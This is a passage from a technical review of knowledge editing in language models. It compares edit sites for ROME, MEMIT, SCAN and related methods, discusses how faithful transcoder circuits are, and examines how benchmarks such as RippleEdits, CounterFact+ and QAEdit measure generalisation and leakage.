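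*Circuit-Diff* pooled the Eiffel Tower edit with the 24 others and counted how often each feature ranked near the top. One feature in layer 7 ranked near the top in 12 of the 25 edits, although the facts were unrelated and the feature had no recognisable meaning. It was at the subject's name and within MEMIT's layers, so it probably responds to how MEMIT writes edits rather than to any particular fact. By contrast, the top feature that disappeared in the Eiffel Tower case recurred only in other edits about France.

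Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found something similar in the weights. To restore the original answers, they trained a single mask that sets a small share of an edited layer's weights to zero. On facts it had not been trained on, the mask made the model prefer the old answer again for 82% of ROME edits and 74% of MEMIT edits in GPT-2 XL. When they applied the mask during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. Edits to different facts thus depend on many of the same weights.

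According to Holmov and colleagues, these edits succeed because the edited layer writes an unusually strong signal that later attention layers pick up, while the old fact remains in the model without reaching the output. Cao and colleagues also found that middle-to-late attention contributes most to the new answer after an edit, whether they used ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning or an instruction in the prompt. This would be expected if attention copies the edited information from "Tower" to the end of the prompt, so it doesn't show that attention would have been a better place to edit. But the finding is a problem for transcoder circuits, because graphs with fixed attention patterns can't explain this change.

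Still, the parts that deliver a new answer might be good places to steer, and Cao and colleagues tested this. An earlier method, SAKE, steers only the last layer. Theirs steers a range of middle-to-late layers, using the same detector to decide when to act and a similar way of computing the correction. On CounterFact, paraphrase success rose from 85% to 93% in GPT-2 XL and from 83% to 91% in LLaMA2-7B, and specificity rose by four or five points. This is encouraging evidence for using circuits from edited models to choose where to steer. But the test covered only 120 edits, the method also compresses the activations before correcting them, and the results come from the best layer range for each model. The test also provides little evidence about where to change weights.

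### Whether the transcoder still fits the edited model

All the *Circuit-Diff* results depend on a transcoder trained to imitate the original MLP layers. After the edit, layers 3 to 10 add outputs to the residual stream that the transcoder was never trained to predict. The difference between these outputs and the transcoder's predictions goes into the error nodes.

Two scores measure how much this matters. Every path to the answer in an attribution graph starts at either a prompt token or an error node, and the replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that starts at tokens. The completeness score measures how much of each node's direct input comes from features or tokens. It is more lenient because a path that starts at an error node still gets credit for its later steps.

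Over 20 trials, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 on edited prompts, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. Paraphrases showed similar drops and prompts about neighbouring facts showed almost none, so the graph is least complete for the edited fact. In the Eiffel Tower case, the replacement score was 0.49 after the edit, so about half of the influence on "Rome" came from error nodes.

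The replacement score drops further when one model receives many edits. Its median on edited prompts fell from 0.47 with one edit to 0.36 with ten, so the main experiments use a fresh model for each fact. A transcoder circuit would be an even less reliable guide to where to make the thousandth edit in a sequence.

The researchers tried to fix this by retraining the transcoder on the edited model, but the scores hardly recovered. Training stopped after only 100 steps, at the first check, because the stopping rule measured performance on general Wikipedia text, which a single edit barely affects. This shows that the training target was wrong for the purpose, but retraining might still work.

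*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) suggests another approach. It trains features to capture only the difference between a base model and a changed one, and builds graphs in which those features interact through the base model. A single MEMIT edit may not require this training, because the vector it adds at each layer is already known. A graph could show that vector as its own node instead of including it in the error nodes.

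### Whether its circuits match the model's computation

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP layer's output accurately and still compute it differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple example, using a model that takes the absolute value of each input separately. When the training data repeated one combination of inputs many times, the transcoder learned a feature for that whole combination, although the model has no such feature. The extra feature lowered the training loss because it let the transcoder reproduce the repeated example with fewer active features.

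This could matter for common facts. Text placing the Eiffel Tower in Paris is very frequent, so a transcoder might learn a feature for the whole phrase even if the model combines several more general parts. That feature would look like an ideal edit site but correspond to nothing in the weights. Olah removed the false feature in the toy model by also training the transcoder to match the MLP layer's Jacobian, the table of derivatives showing how each output responds to each input. But he presents this result as preliminary and doesn't expect an exact match to be desirable in real models.

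Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out a layer that the model needs. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a small model that computes a logical function in two steps, one per layer. Their cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs perfectly using only first-layer features, even though removing the second layer's neuron stops the model from computing the function. Someone who relied on this circuit to choose where to edit could never pick the second layer.

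Training encourages such shortcuts because it penalises active features. Once a first-layer feature is active, letting it write to later layers as well adds little to the penalty, whereas activating another feature in a later layer adds more. Lange and colleagues also found that in a real model, Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions in the cross-layer transcoder's graphs came from the first two layers, while those from per-layer transcoders were spread fairly evenly over depth. Someone choosing a layer to edit could therefore make a very different choice depending on the kind of transcoder used. Nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma-2-2B, however, so the per-layer graphs could be the misleading ones.

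A better-trained transcoder can still have the wrong circuit. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base distribute a fixed number of active features over the model's 36 layers. It left 27.1% of the MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 32.2% for the usual design, and gave higher replacement and completeness scores. Those scores measure how much of a graph runs through features instead of errors, but the toy transcoder of Lange and colleagues made no errors and still had the wrong circuit.

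The distribution of features in the new transcoder partly supports their argument. Layer 3 had 13.8 active features per token, more than expected from its low reconstruction error, and the last layer had only 0.9. But the number of active features peaked at layer 16, so this transcoder had not moved everything into the first layers.

The best reply to these worries is that researchers can test a circuit on the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the features belong to the transcoder, but the effects of changing them are measured in the original model's output. A badly wrong circuit would tend to predict effects that don't occur. The circuits in *Circuit-Diff* pass a test of this kind, since patching an equal number of random features had much less effect. But the test is coarse, because adding a vector that promotes "Rome" will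 raise the logit of "Rome" even if the model never computes that vector in the way the graph suggests.

SCAN and TCPE use per-layer transcoders, so the shortcut across layers doesn't affect them directly. They could still be affected by the false features within a layer that Olah describes.

### Many features are single neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared the features of 13 open-source transcoders with the MLP neurons they were meant to improve on. They called a feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder each had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Neuron features made up about half of all feature activations in late layers. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for every transcoder but one.

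The neuron features also matched the MLP layer more closely than the other features did. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP layer's. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05.

Most of the other features also depended on the random starting point of training. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in that starting point and looked for features that both had learned. In transcoders with 128,000 features, close to the width SCAN uses for Qwen3-8B, about 16,500 features had a match in the other transcoder, and these accounted for 21.6% of activations. About two thirds of the matching features were neuron features.

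This is especially concerning for SCAN, because its filter keeps mostly shallow features at the last subject token. Neuron features are much rarer in early layers, where they made up at most a third of graph nodes, and even less under stricter pruning. If the other features there are as unstable as in layer 22, SCAN could select different features for the same fact after the transcoder is retrained. The edits might still behave alike, since different features can add up to a similar vector, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

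However, neuron features were active only about a third as often as the neurons they matched, so a feature can be more selective even when it writes in the same direction. That could reduce leakage to the Louvre if the edit acts through the feature rather than the neuron's own weights. Transcoders were also much better at picking out specific two-word phrases. The feature chosen for a phrase responded most strongly to that phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. This may help explain why SCAN recognises paraphrases so well, since names such as "Eiffel Tower" are two-word phrases.

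Learned features can also give smaller circuits. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test on subject-verb agreement in which about 100 features explained most of a small model's behaviour, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Those features came from a related kind of sparse network, not a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite newer work in which a better attribution method gave neuron circuits as compact as those from learned features, at least in some settings. They also caution that their faithfulness tests use derivatives rather than interventions, and that their evidence on cross-layer transcoders is preliminary. Even so, their results are a good reason to compare feature edits with neuron edits as well as with edits to whole layers.

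### An influential feature is not yet an edit site

Patching shows that a group of features can change the answer on one prompt, but not that those features are the best place to store a new answer. Causal tracing had the same limitation, since the layers that strongly affected recall were not the ones where edits worked best. The patching tests also measured only the logits of the old and new answers on the edit prompt, not whether the change carried over to paraphrases or altered neighbouring facts.

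SCAN edits only part of its circuit because facts with the same answer can share features. In the Eiffel Tower case, the second-ranked feature among those that disappeared responds most strongly to text about the Louvre Museum in Paris. Turning it off may well help remove the old answer, but the model may need the same feature to recall where the Louvre is.

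## Whether the choice of site affects logically entailed facts

An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to a city outside France can work on every paraphrase and leave the Louvre in Paris, yet the model may still place the tower in France. RippleEdits gave the first broad measurements of this problem in 2023.

### The first RippleEdits results

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND. MEND trains a second network to turn gradients into weight changes. They also tested a baseline that leaves the weights unchanged and starts the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over recent, random and popular facts.

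| Criterion | MEND, GPT-2 XL | ROME, GPT-2 XL | MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | Fact in prompt, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 | 44.4 |
| Compositionality I | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 | 89.8 |
| Compositionality II | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 | 82.2 |
| Relation specificity | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 | 85.6 |

GPT-3 is a far larger model, but the prompt baseline also did best within a single model. On popular subjects in LLaMA-7B, it scored 57.2% on logical generalization and 78.0% on relation specificity, while ROME scored 22.0% and 20.6%. Subject aliasing was the only test on which every method did well, with scores of at least 86.8% in every setting.

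These results are weak evidence about edit sites, because the three weight editors differ in both site and update rule. They do show that a model can recall an edited fact and still get entailed facts wrong, since Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had succeeded. In a sample of 200 ROME failures in LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of cases, avoided answering in 45% and gave a different wrong answer in the rest.

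Famous subjects were especially hard. ROME's logical generalization in GPT-J was 53.8% on random facts and 5.5% on popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects have more related facts to update. A model may also have learned directly that the Eiffel Tower is in France, without inferring it from the tower's location in Paris.

### Where a two-step question loses the edit

Suppose ROME has edited layer 18 of GPT-2 XL so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and a prompt asks which country the tower's city is in. At the token "Tower", layer 18 now writes "Rome" into the residual stream, and attention in later layers copies it to the end of the prompt. Up to this point, the edit works as it does when the prompt asks for the city itself.

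The model still has to get from Rome to Italy. When a prompt names Rome, early and middle MLP layers can supply "Italy" at the token "Rome", but this prompt doesn't contain that token. The vector at the end of the prompt may not represent Rome until, say, layer 30, after the layers that usually look up a city's country. Unless a later layer also stores the fact that Rome is in Italy, the model can't make this step and may still answer "France".

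Edits carry over less well to entailed facts when the edited fact is the second step in the reasoning. A question about the city of the tower that houses the restaurant Le Jules Verne doesn't name the Eiffel Tower, so the model must first identify the tower, which may happen at layer 25 and at a different token. ROME's edit takes effect only when the vector entering the edited matrix at layer 18 resembles the tower's key. In this case, the model would look up the tower's city in later layers, which ROME did not edit and which may still produce "Paris".

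This account would also explain why the prompt baseline does well. It puts the word "Rome" in the text, where early layers can look up its country as usual.

In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, processes the intermediate answer to a two-step question in earlier layers than the final answer. They replaced the subject in 100 two-step questions, then restored one attention head at a time to its original output. Heads that mainly recovered the intermediate answer had a median layer of 23, compared with 31 for heads that mainly recovered the final answer. But only 23 heads fell into these two groups, and another 31 contributed to both answers. The test also doesn't show which MLP layers supply the second fact.

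The RippleEdits scores fit this explanation less well. An edit at the subject's name should do worse when the edited fact is the second step of the inference (compositionality II) than when it is the first (compositionality I). ROME scored almost the same on both, but MEMIT scored 45.2% on I and 21.2% on II for popular subjects in GPT-2 XL.

If the problem is that too few layers remain after the edit, an earlier edit should help when the edited fact comes first. The layer-by-layer tests of Datta and colleagues do not clearly support this. In all three models, the best layer for portability was earlier than the best layer for rewriting on CounterFact, but later on zsRE.

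### SUIT: a narrower update at the same layers

*SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) edits the same layers as MEMIT and AlphaEdit but changes the update rule. It strips the subject's key of the directions that many subjects share. It also limits the change in the residual stream to two directions, one mainly for promoting the new answer and the other for suppressing the old one.

This protects neighbouring facts well. After 1,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3 in batches of 100, specificity was 74.2%, compared with 31.0% for AlphaEdit. Entailed facts hardly benefited. These are the accuracies for 100 single edits to popular subjects in RippleEdits:

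| Criterion | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 0.188 | 0.210 | 0.257 |
| Compositionality I | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.497 |
| Compositionality II | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Subject aliasing | 0.131 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Preservation | 0.074 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Relation specificity | 0.220 | 0.597 | 0.500 |

SUIT's advantage over AlphaEdit on entailed facts is too small to mean much with 100 edits. SUIT's lower relation specificity makes sense, because removing what the tower shares with other subjects doesn't help the model distinguish a question about the tower's location from one about its opening date.

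The zeros on compositionality II would be expected if the edit is missing where it is needed. But MEMIT scored 21.2% on this criterion in the earlier test, and identical zeros for three methods could also mean that very few questions were usable. MEMIT's 13.1% on aliases is also odd, given how easy that criterion was in 2023. Many of its edits may have failed.

### ChainEdit: writing the entailed facts as well

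ChainEdit keeps the same site and update rule but edits more facts. Dong and colleagues mined Wikidata for rules, such as "a person's mother is their father's spouse", and used a language model to identify the ones that usually hold. A similar rule would place a landmark in the same country as its city. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ChainEdit would query the model for Rome's country and then write both "Rome" and "Italy" into the weights.

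In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised MEMIT's logical generalization from 18.6% to 58.7%. Much of the gain probably comes from direct recall, because the rules cover RippleEdits relations and the extra edits often supply the answers to the test questions. The combined score for the two kinds of compositionality rose only from 34.3% to 37.4%.

The extra facts also interfered with each other. MEMIT's rewrite success fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, which Dong and colleagues attribute to how it handles several edits to one subject. "Rome" and "Italy" need different values but have nearly the same key, so a least-squares update tends to produce a value between the two. MEMIT-Merge, a variant designed for this case, kept rewrite success at 98.2%.

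Without the added facts, changing the editor made little difference. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, logical generalization was 22.1% with MEMIT, 16.5% with fine-tuning and 17.6% with LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to the model's weight matrices. These methods don't all change the same weights, so the similar scores are weak evidence that the site was not the main obstacle, although their update rules also differ.

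Missing knowledge was not the main obstacle either. When Dong and colleagues kept only questions whose intermediate facts the Llama model had learned, MEMIT-Merge still scored 19.5% on logical generalization and 34.6% on compositionality. When the prompt stated the intermediate fact instead, the scores were 33.1% and 68.4%. The model may have learned that Rome is in Italy but be unable to retrieve this halfway through a question. The higher scores may also reflect copying, since a prompt that states "Rome is in Italy" already contains the answer.

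### Joint neighbourhood optimization: planning the facts together

Huang and colleagues changed the update rule and the set of facts. Their method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), uses ChainEdit's approach to find facts that should change with the edit. It also collects facts about the same subject that should stay the same, such as the tower's opening date. It then chooses the values for all the edited facts together by minimising

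$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^*\mid v_i) + \alpha\sum_i (1+d_i)\lVert v_i-Wk_i\rVert^2 + \beta\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert^2$$

The first sum rewards values $v_i$ that produce the new answers $o_i^*$. The sum weighted by $\alpha$ keeps each change small, especially when the edited fact's key points in a similar direction to the key of a fact that should stay unchanged; $d_i$ measures this similarity. The sum weighted by $\beta$ penalizes very different values for facts with similar keys, because one matrix can't easily map nearly identical inputs to very different outputs. If the chosen values no longer produce the right answers, JNO skips the edit, as it did for 31 of 839 requests in LLaMA3.

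A controlled experiment separates the effect of the extra facts from the effect of the new way of choosing values. All versions used a MEMIT-style weight update. The scores are percentages.

| Version | Logical generalization | Compositionality | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested edit only | 58.5 | 39.1 | 43.8 |
| Related facts added | 61.6 | 43.9 | 46.5 |
| Related facts added and values chosen jointly | 69.7 | 55.8 | 69.2 |

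Adding the related facts helped a little, and choosing their values jointly helped much more. This is good evidence that the update rule can substantially affect entailed facts without changing the edit site. The full method, which uses an AlphaEdit-style update, scored 72.1% on logical generalization in LLaMA3, while AlphaEdit with the same related facts scored 60.5%.

These scores can't be compared directly with those from ChainEdit. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Dong and colleagues reported 18.6% logical generalization for plain MEMIT, while Huang and colleagues reported 58.5% for a MEMIT-style edit without any related facts. That gap is about as large as ChainEdit's entire improvement, so only comparisons within each paper are useful.

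### A change of layers

Huang and colleagues also include a comparison that comes close to changing only the site. One of their baselines, AlphaEdit with BLUE, applies AlphaEdit's kind of update only at selected boundary layers. The table lists the scores for ordinary AlphaEdit first, then those for AlphaEdit with BLUE.

| Model | Logical generalization | Compositionality | Relation specificity |
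|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 60.4 / 59.7 | 43.8 / 47.2 | 31.8 / 43.6 |
| GPT-J | 60.4 / 58.3 | 43.5 / 45.8 | 43.6 / 48.8 |
| LLaMA3 | 60.5 / 56.9 | 43.2 / 44.6 | 55.7 / 54.3 |

In every model, the boundary layers did slightly better on compositional questions and slightly worse on logical generalization. These small differences may not come from the site alone, because editing fewer layers also changes each layer's share of the correction. The choice among MLP layers therefore seems to matter less for entailed facts than how the values are chosen. But both sets of edits were confined to MLP layers, and a site that includes attention might behave differently.

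### MCircKE: components from multi-step circuits

MCircKE, the method of Zhao and colleagues, chooses such a site from a circuit for the multi-step question itself. It joins the original facts in a chain into one prompt, for example about the head of state of Fernando Santos's country. A second prompt replaces Santos with Lionel Messi but otherwise has the same wording.

The method then scores every connection $e$ between components, which are MLP layers and the separate weight matrices of each attention head:

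$$\text{score}_e = (a_e - b_e)\,\bar{g}_e$$

Here $a_e$ is the activation passing along the connection on the original prompt, and $b_e$ is the activation on the second prompt. The last factor, $\bar{g}_e$, is the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, averaged over five points between the two prompts. This is integrated gradients applied to connections. MCircKE keeps the connections with the largest absolute scores (4,000 in GPT-2 Large) and trains LoRA additions only in the components they join. The basic version trains only on the edited fact, without multi-step questions.

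The main baseline is CaKE, which keeps the ordinary model structure and trains on synthetic multi-step questions that use the new fact. The table gives accuracy on MQuAKE questions of two to four steps, then accuracy on the edited facts.

| Method | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 24.1 / 48.9 | 25.6 / 52.9 | 9.8 / 47.6 | 31.2 / 35.9 |
| ROME | 15.0 / 53.0 | 12.5 / 61.5 | 23.2 / 52.5 | 39.0 / 85.8 |
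| CaKE | 35.0 / 71.7 | 40.5 / 76.7 | 56.3 / 85.3 | 35.4 / 84.5 |
| MCircKE | 50.4 / 64.9 | 49.0 / 73.9 | 59.3 / 85.2 | 46.2 / 87.9 |

MCircKE did best on multi-step questions in all four models, though its lead over CaKE was only 2.9 points in GPT-J. MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which Zhao and colleagues tested in the two GPT-2 models, both scored below 10%.

An ablation comes closer to isolating the site. It trained different parts of GPT-2 Large on 1,000 cases:

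| Part trained | Edited fact | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 61.4 | 39.3 |
| All MLP layers | 58.9 | 26.0 |
| Random connections | 26.4 | 15.1 |
| MCircKE's circuit | 73.2 | 67.7 |

Training only the MLP layers nearly matched training the whole model when tested on the edited fact, but did much worse on multi-step questions. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that the edit site matters for entailed facts, and it is consistent with the idea that a model needs more than a stored "Rome" to infer "Italy".

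The random control is harder to interpret. It matches the number of connections, but not necessarily the number of trainable weights. The paper divides GPT-2 Large into about 2,900 components, so 4,000 random connections should touch most of them. It is strange that training those components did so much worse than training the whole model.

MCircKE also has an advantage over a general editor because it finds the circuit on the same chain of facts that the test question uses. If it selected components for moving from the Eiffel Tower to a city and then to a country, success on that question wouldn't show that the model could also name the river running through the city. A fairer test would find the circuit on the country question and test the edit on the river question. The edit might succeed there, since circuits for different MQuAKE questions overlapped much more than random sets did, but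 Zhao and colleagues didn't run this test.

They also did not test neighbouring facts. They checked for side effects with two general benchmarks, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, where scores changed by 0.10 and 0.24 points. An edit could barely change either score and still alter a neighbouring fact, for example by making the model place the Louvre in Rome.

### What this could mean for transcoder features

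MCircKE's circuits consist of whole MLP layers and attention components, so they don't show whether transcoder features are good edit sites for entailed facts. Liu and colleagues report no ripple scores for SCAN. On ordinary facts, Xue and colleagues tested TCPE only for rewrites, paraphrases and specificity.

SCAN may do poorly on entailed facts because it keeps only a small part of its circuit. When Zhao and colleagues kept only 100 to 300 connections in GPT-2 Large, accuracy on the edited fact stayed at about 62%, but accuracy on four-step questions dropped to about 25%. Performance levelled off only above 2,000 connections. SCAN also selects features at the subject's name, which suits direct recall better than later steps.

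SCAN might also fail to apply the edit to a question about Le Jules Verne, because the question doesn't contain the tower's name and would probably activate too few of the stored features. A question about the tower's country might activate enough of them, but SCAN trains its correction to produce "Rome", so the model could answer "Rome" when the question calls for "Italy".

Building the circuit from two-step questions as well would bring in features from later layers and other tokens. Some would be features that SCAN's filter removes because other facts also use them, such as the language features that Stieltjes and Lijphart share. Including them might help the model reach "Italy", but could also change its answers about other landmarks.

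## Which benchmarks and test designs can tell edit sites apart

Testing SCAN on entailed facts would help only if the questions could distinguish between edit sites. If two sites both score 99%, or both score 2%, the test can't show which is better, so the questions must be neither too easy nor too hard. The prompts must also activate the parts of the model where the edits differ.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* applies ROME separately at four layers of GPT-J and runs several tests on each, which allows a direct check of whether the tests can tell edit sites apart. The CounterFact scores cover 100 facts and use the lenient rule that compares two probabilities. The two-step questions come from MQuAKE, and the model has to generate the answer. All figures are percentages.

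| Layer | Rewrite | Paraphrase | Neighbours | Two steps, edited fact first | Two steps, edited fact second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 76.3 | 28.3 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 69.3 | 22.5 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 97.0 | 92.5 | 65.6 | 14.2 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 94.0 | 73.0 | 65.6 | 3.3 | 10.0 |

Rewrite success varies by 6 points, while paraphrase success varies by 26.5. Even paraphrase success barely distinguishes layer 5 from layer 10 under this rule, because both layers score close to 100%. The layers rank in opposite orders on the two kinds of two-step question.

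### Rewrite success and paraphrases

Rewrite success is the weakest of these tests, since most layers score close to the maximum, partly because of how the test is scored. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared the usual scoring with a more realistic version on QAEdit, a set of ordinary questions that the model had answered wrongly before the edit.

Under the usual scoring, the model receives the correct earlier tokens of the answer while it predicts each next one. This is called teacher forcing. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model starts with the wrong name, the test still supplies "Wilhelm" and asks for the next token. The test also stops at the length of the correct answer and gives credit for each matching token. In the realistic version, an instruction precedes the question, the model writes freely until it stops, and another language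 model judges the whole answer. These are the rewrite scores for single edits to Llama-3-8B:

| Method | Usual scoring | Realistic scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100.0% | 56.0% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% |

The realistic scores differ more between methods and rank them differently. When each difference was tested separately, removing teacher forcing usually had less effect than letting the model decide when to stop. With no instruction before the question, ROME's score fell from 98.5% to 96.7% without teacher forcing. Letting it write past the length of the correct answer lowered its score from 95.4% to 47.8%. Some edited models kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and others added false statements after a correct answer.

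Free generation therefore lets scores vary more, but it also tests whether the model can finish a sentence. If edits at two sites both produce "Rome" but one model then repeats the word ten times, that edit is faulty, though the model may still have learned the fact. A comparison of sites should score the first answer and the full text separately. Yang and colleagues compared methods, not layers, so it is unclear how well free generation would distinguish sites.

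Sequential editing can lower scores so much that a benchmark can't tell edit sites apart. After 1,000 edits on QAEdit, ROME's realistic score was 0.1% in all three models tested. MEMIT collapsed similarly in the SCAN comparison.

CounterFact paraphrases are more useful if the scoring is strict. When Yang and colleagues scored the tokens of the new answer instead of comparing two probabilities, ROME got between 42% and 47% on paraphrases in the three models, which leaves plenty of room for another site to do better or worse. The paraphrases still contain the subject's name, so they test whether an edit at that name still works when the surrounding words change, but not whether it works in other formats. Guo and colleagues found sites that tied on paraphrases but differed on multiple-choice questions, so a comparison should include both.

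### When neighbour scores hardly move

The usual CounterFact neighbour score can miss a lot of damage. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* tested this by weakening the term in MEMIT's objective that protects other knowledge. It wrote 2,000 facts at once into Llama-3-8B-Instruct and reduced the term's strength by a factor of 10,000 over five settings.

The usual neighbour score fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%, and the unedited model scored 89.3%. But the share of neighbouring prompts on which the edited model kept its original top prediction fell from 95.4% to 74.1%. If two edit sites differed this much in their effect on neighbouring facts, their usual scores would differ by less than 3 points.

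zsRE's locality questions have a worse problem when researchers score them against the dataset's answers. Only about a third of those answers agreed with what Llama-3 said before any edit. The unedited model produced the exact expected answer for just 0.2% of questions, and the score rose to about 5% after heavy editing. Giving credit for each token doesn't solve this. The model got 37.6% of the tokens right even on questions where its own answer disagreed with the dataset, because a test that supplies "Massachusetts" makes "Institute of Technology" easy to predict.

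Comparing each edited model with the original avoids these problems. On the same zsRE questions, agreement with the original top prediction fell from 82.6% to 29.4% as the protection weakened. This comparison also ranked ten editing methods in almost the same order on CounterFact and zsRE, with a rank correlation of 0.97, while the correlations for the two usual kinds of score were only 0.28 and −0.09.

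Agreement measures only the next token, so it counts a change from "Paris" to "the" as damage even if the model goes on to write "the city of Paris". The large changes on zsRE also followed 2,000 edits. A single edit to a fact about the Eiffel Tower would probably leave the answers to most unrelated questions unchanged, whichever site was edited, so zsRE would again do little to distinguish the sites.

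### CounterFact+: mentioning the edited fact first

An ordinary question about the Louvre doesn't mention the Eiffel Tower, so an edit at the tower's name can affect the answer only if the Louvre's name produces similar activations at the edited layer. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) introduces CounterFact+, a benchmark that tests what happens when the edited subject is also in the text. It puts the edited fact in front of each neighbour prompt. For the running example, the prompt would be "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in".

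In one of their examples, they edited GPT-2 medium to place the Louvre in Rome. Once the text had mentioned the Louvre, the model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They call such edits "loud facts". The table shows how often GPT-J still preferred the correct answer for a neighbouring fact:

| Model | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
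| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

ROME and fine-tuning tied on the original benchmark but were 21 points apart on CounterFact+. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's score fell from 76% to 14%.

The unedited model's score also fell by 20 points, so part of each drop comes from the added sentence. A model may repeat a city it has just read. The fair measure is how far each edited model scores below the unedited one on the same prompts. That gap is 9 points for fine-tuning and 30 for ROME. Fine-tuning's advantage may also come from a weaker edit, since it does worse than ROME on paraphrases.

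CounterFact+ should be useful for comparing sites because it tests a route for leakage that ordinary neighbour prompts don't. The edited layer writes "Rome" at the Eiffel Tower's name, and later attention can carry it to the end of a sentence about the Louvre. Sites that write a stronger or earlier signal might leak more this way while scoring the same on ordinary neighbours. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues didn't vary the layer, so this remains to be tested.

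### Leakage to other facts about the same subject

CounterFact's neighbours all have a different subject from the edit, so they are an easy test for any edit that depends on the subject's name. A harder test is to ask something else about the edited subject, such as when the Eiffel Tower opened. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added such questions to CounterFact in *Relation Also Knows*. In their example, when ROME changes the German footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to British, the model's answers to other questions about him, such as those about his wife, also shift towards Britain.

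An edit passes if the correct answer to the other question is still more probable than the edit's new answer. For the tower's opening date, "1889" would only have to beat "Rome". The unedited models score 100%, because the test uses only facts that were their top predictions. ROME did far worse on the same subject than on neighbouring ones:

| Model | Neighbouring subjects | Same subject |
|---|---|---|
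| GPT-2 XL | 76.0% | 41.1% |
| GPT-J | 79.4% | 48.5% |
| Llama-2 7B | 77.4% | 53.6% |

The paper attributes the failure to the position of the edit. The words that specify the relation often come after the last subject token, so an edit at that token can't easily depend on the relation. The paper's method, RETS, instead edits the MLP layer at the end of the prompt, using layer 36 in GPT-2 XL. The vector there contains more information about the relation but less about the subject, so RETS adds a constraint that protects the outputs for prompts about other subjects.

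RETS changes the token, the layer and the update rule together. The version without the extra constraint comes closer to isolating the site, since its formula is then essentially ROME's. These are the GPT-2 XL results:

| Edit | Paraphrase | Neighbouring subjects | Same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME at the subject | 96.4% | 76.0% | 41.1% |
| RETS without the constraint | 67.2% | 35.1% | 86.9% |
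| RETS | 71.5% | 68.6% | 78.5% |

Of the first two edits, the one at the subject affects answers to other questions about the same person or place, and the one at the end of the prompt affects answers to the same question about other people or places. A benchmark that tested only neighbouring subjects would therefore make the first site look much better, while one that tested only other facts about the subject would favour the second. The two edits also differ in strength and depth, but the gaps of more than 40 points in each direction are strong evidence that measuring specificity requires both tests.

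The relation-specificity questions in RippleEdits are a similar test. RippleEdits scores can differ between edit sites, as the comparison of AlphaEdit with and without boundary layers showed in Qwen2.5.

Same-subject questions matter for SCAN because its published locality scores come from questions about other subjects. Activations at the subject's name don't depend on the words that follow, so if the trigger fired on a question about the tower's opening date, SCAN would apply its full correction towards "Rome". This is an inference from how SCAN works, not a measured failure. A good test would report the same-subject score with the trigger on and off, to separate the features' effect from the trigger's.

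### Two-step questions

Two-step questions can test parts of the model that direct questions don't, but edited models often score very low on them. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-J answered only 7.6% of MQuAKE's multi-step questions correctly after ROME edits. On RippleEdits, three editing methods scored zero on questions in which the edited fact was the second step. Scores this low would make differences between edit sites hard to see.

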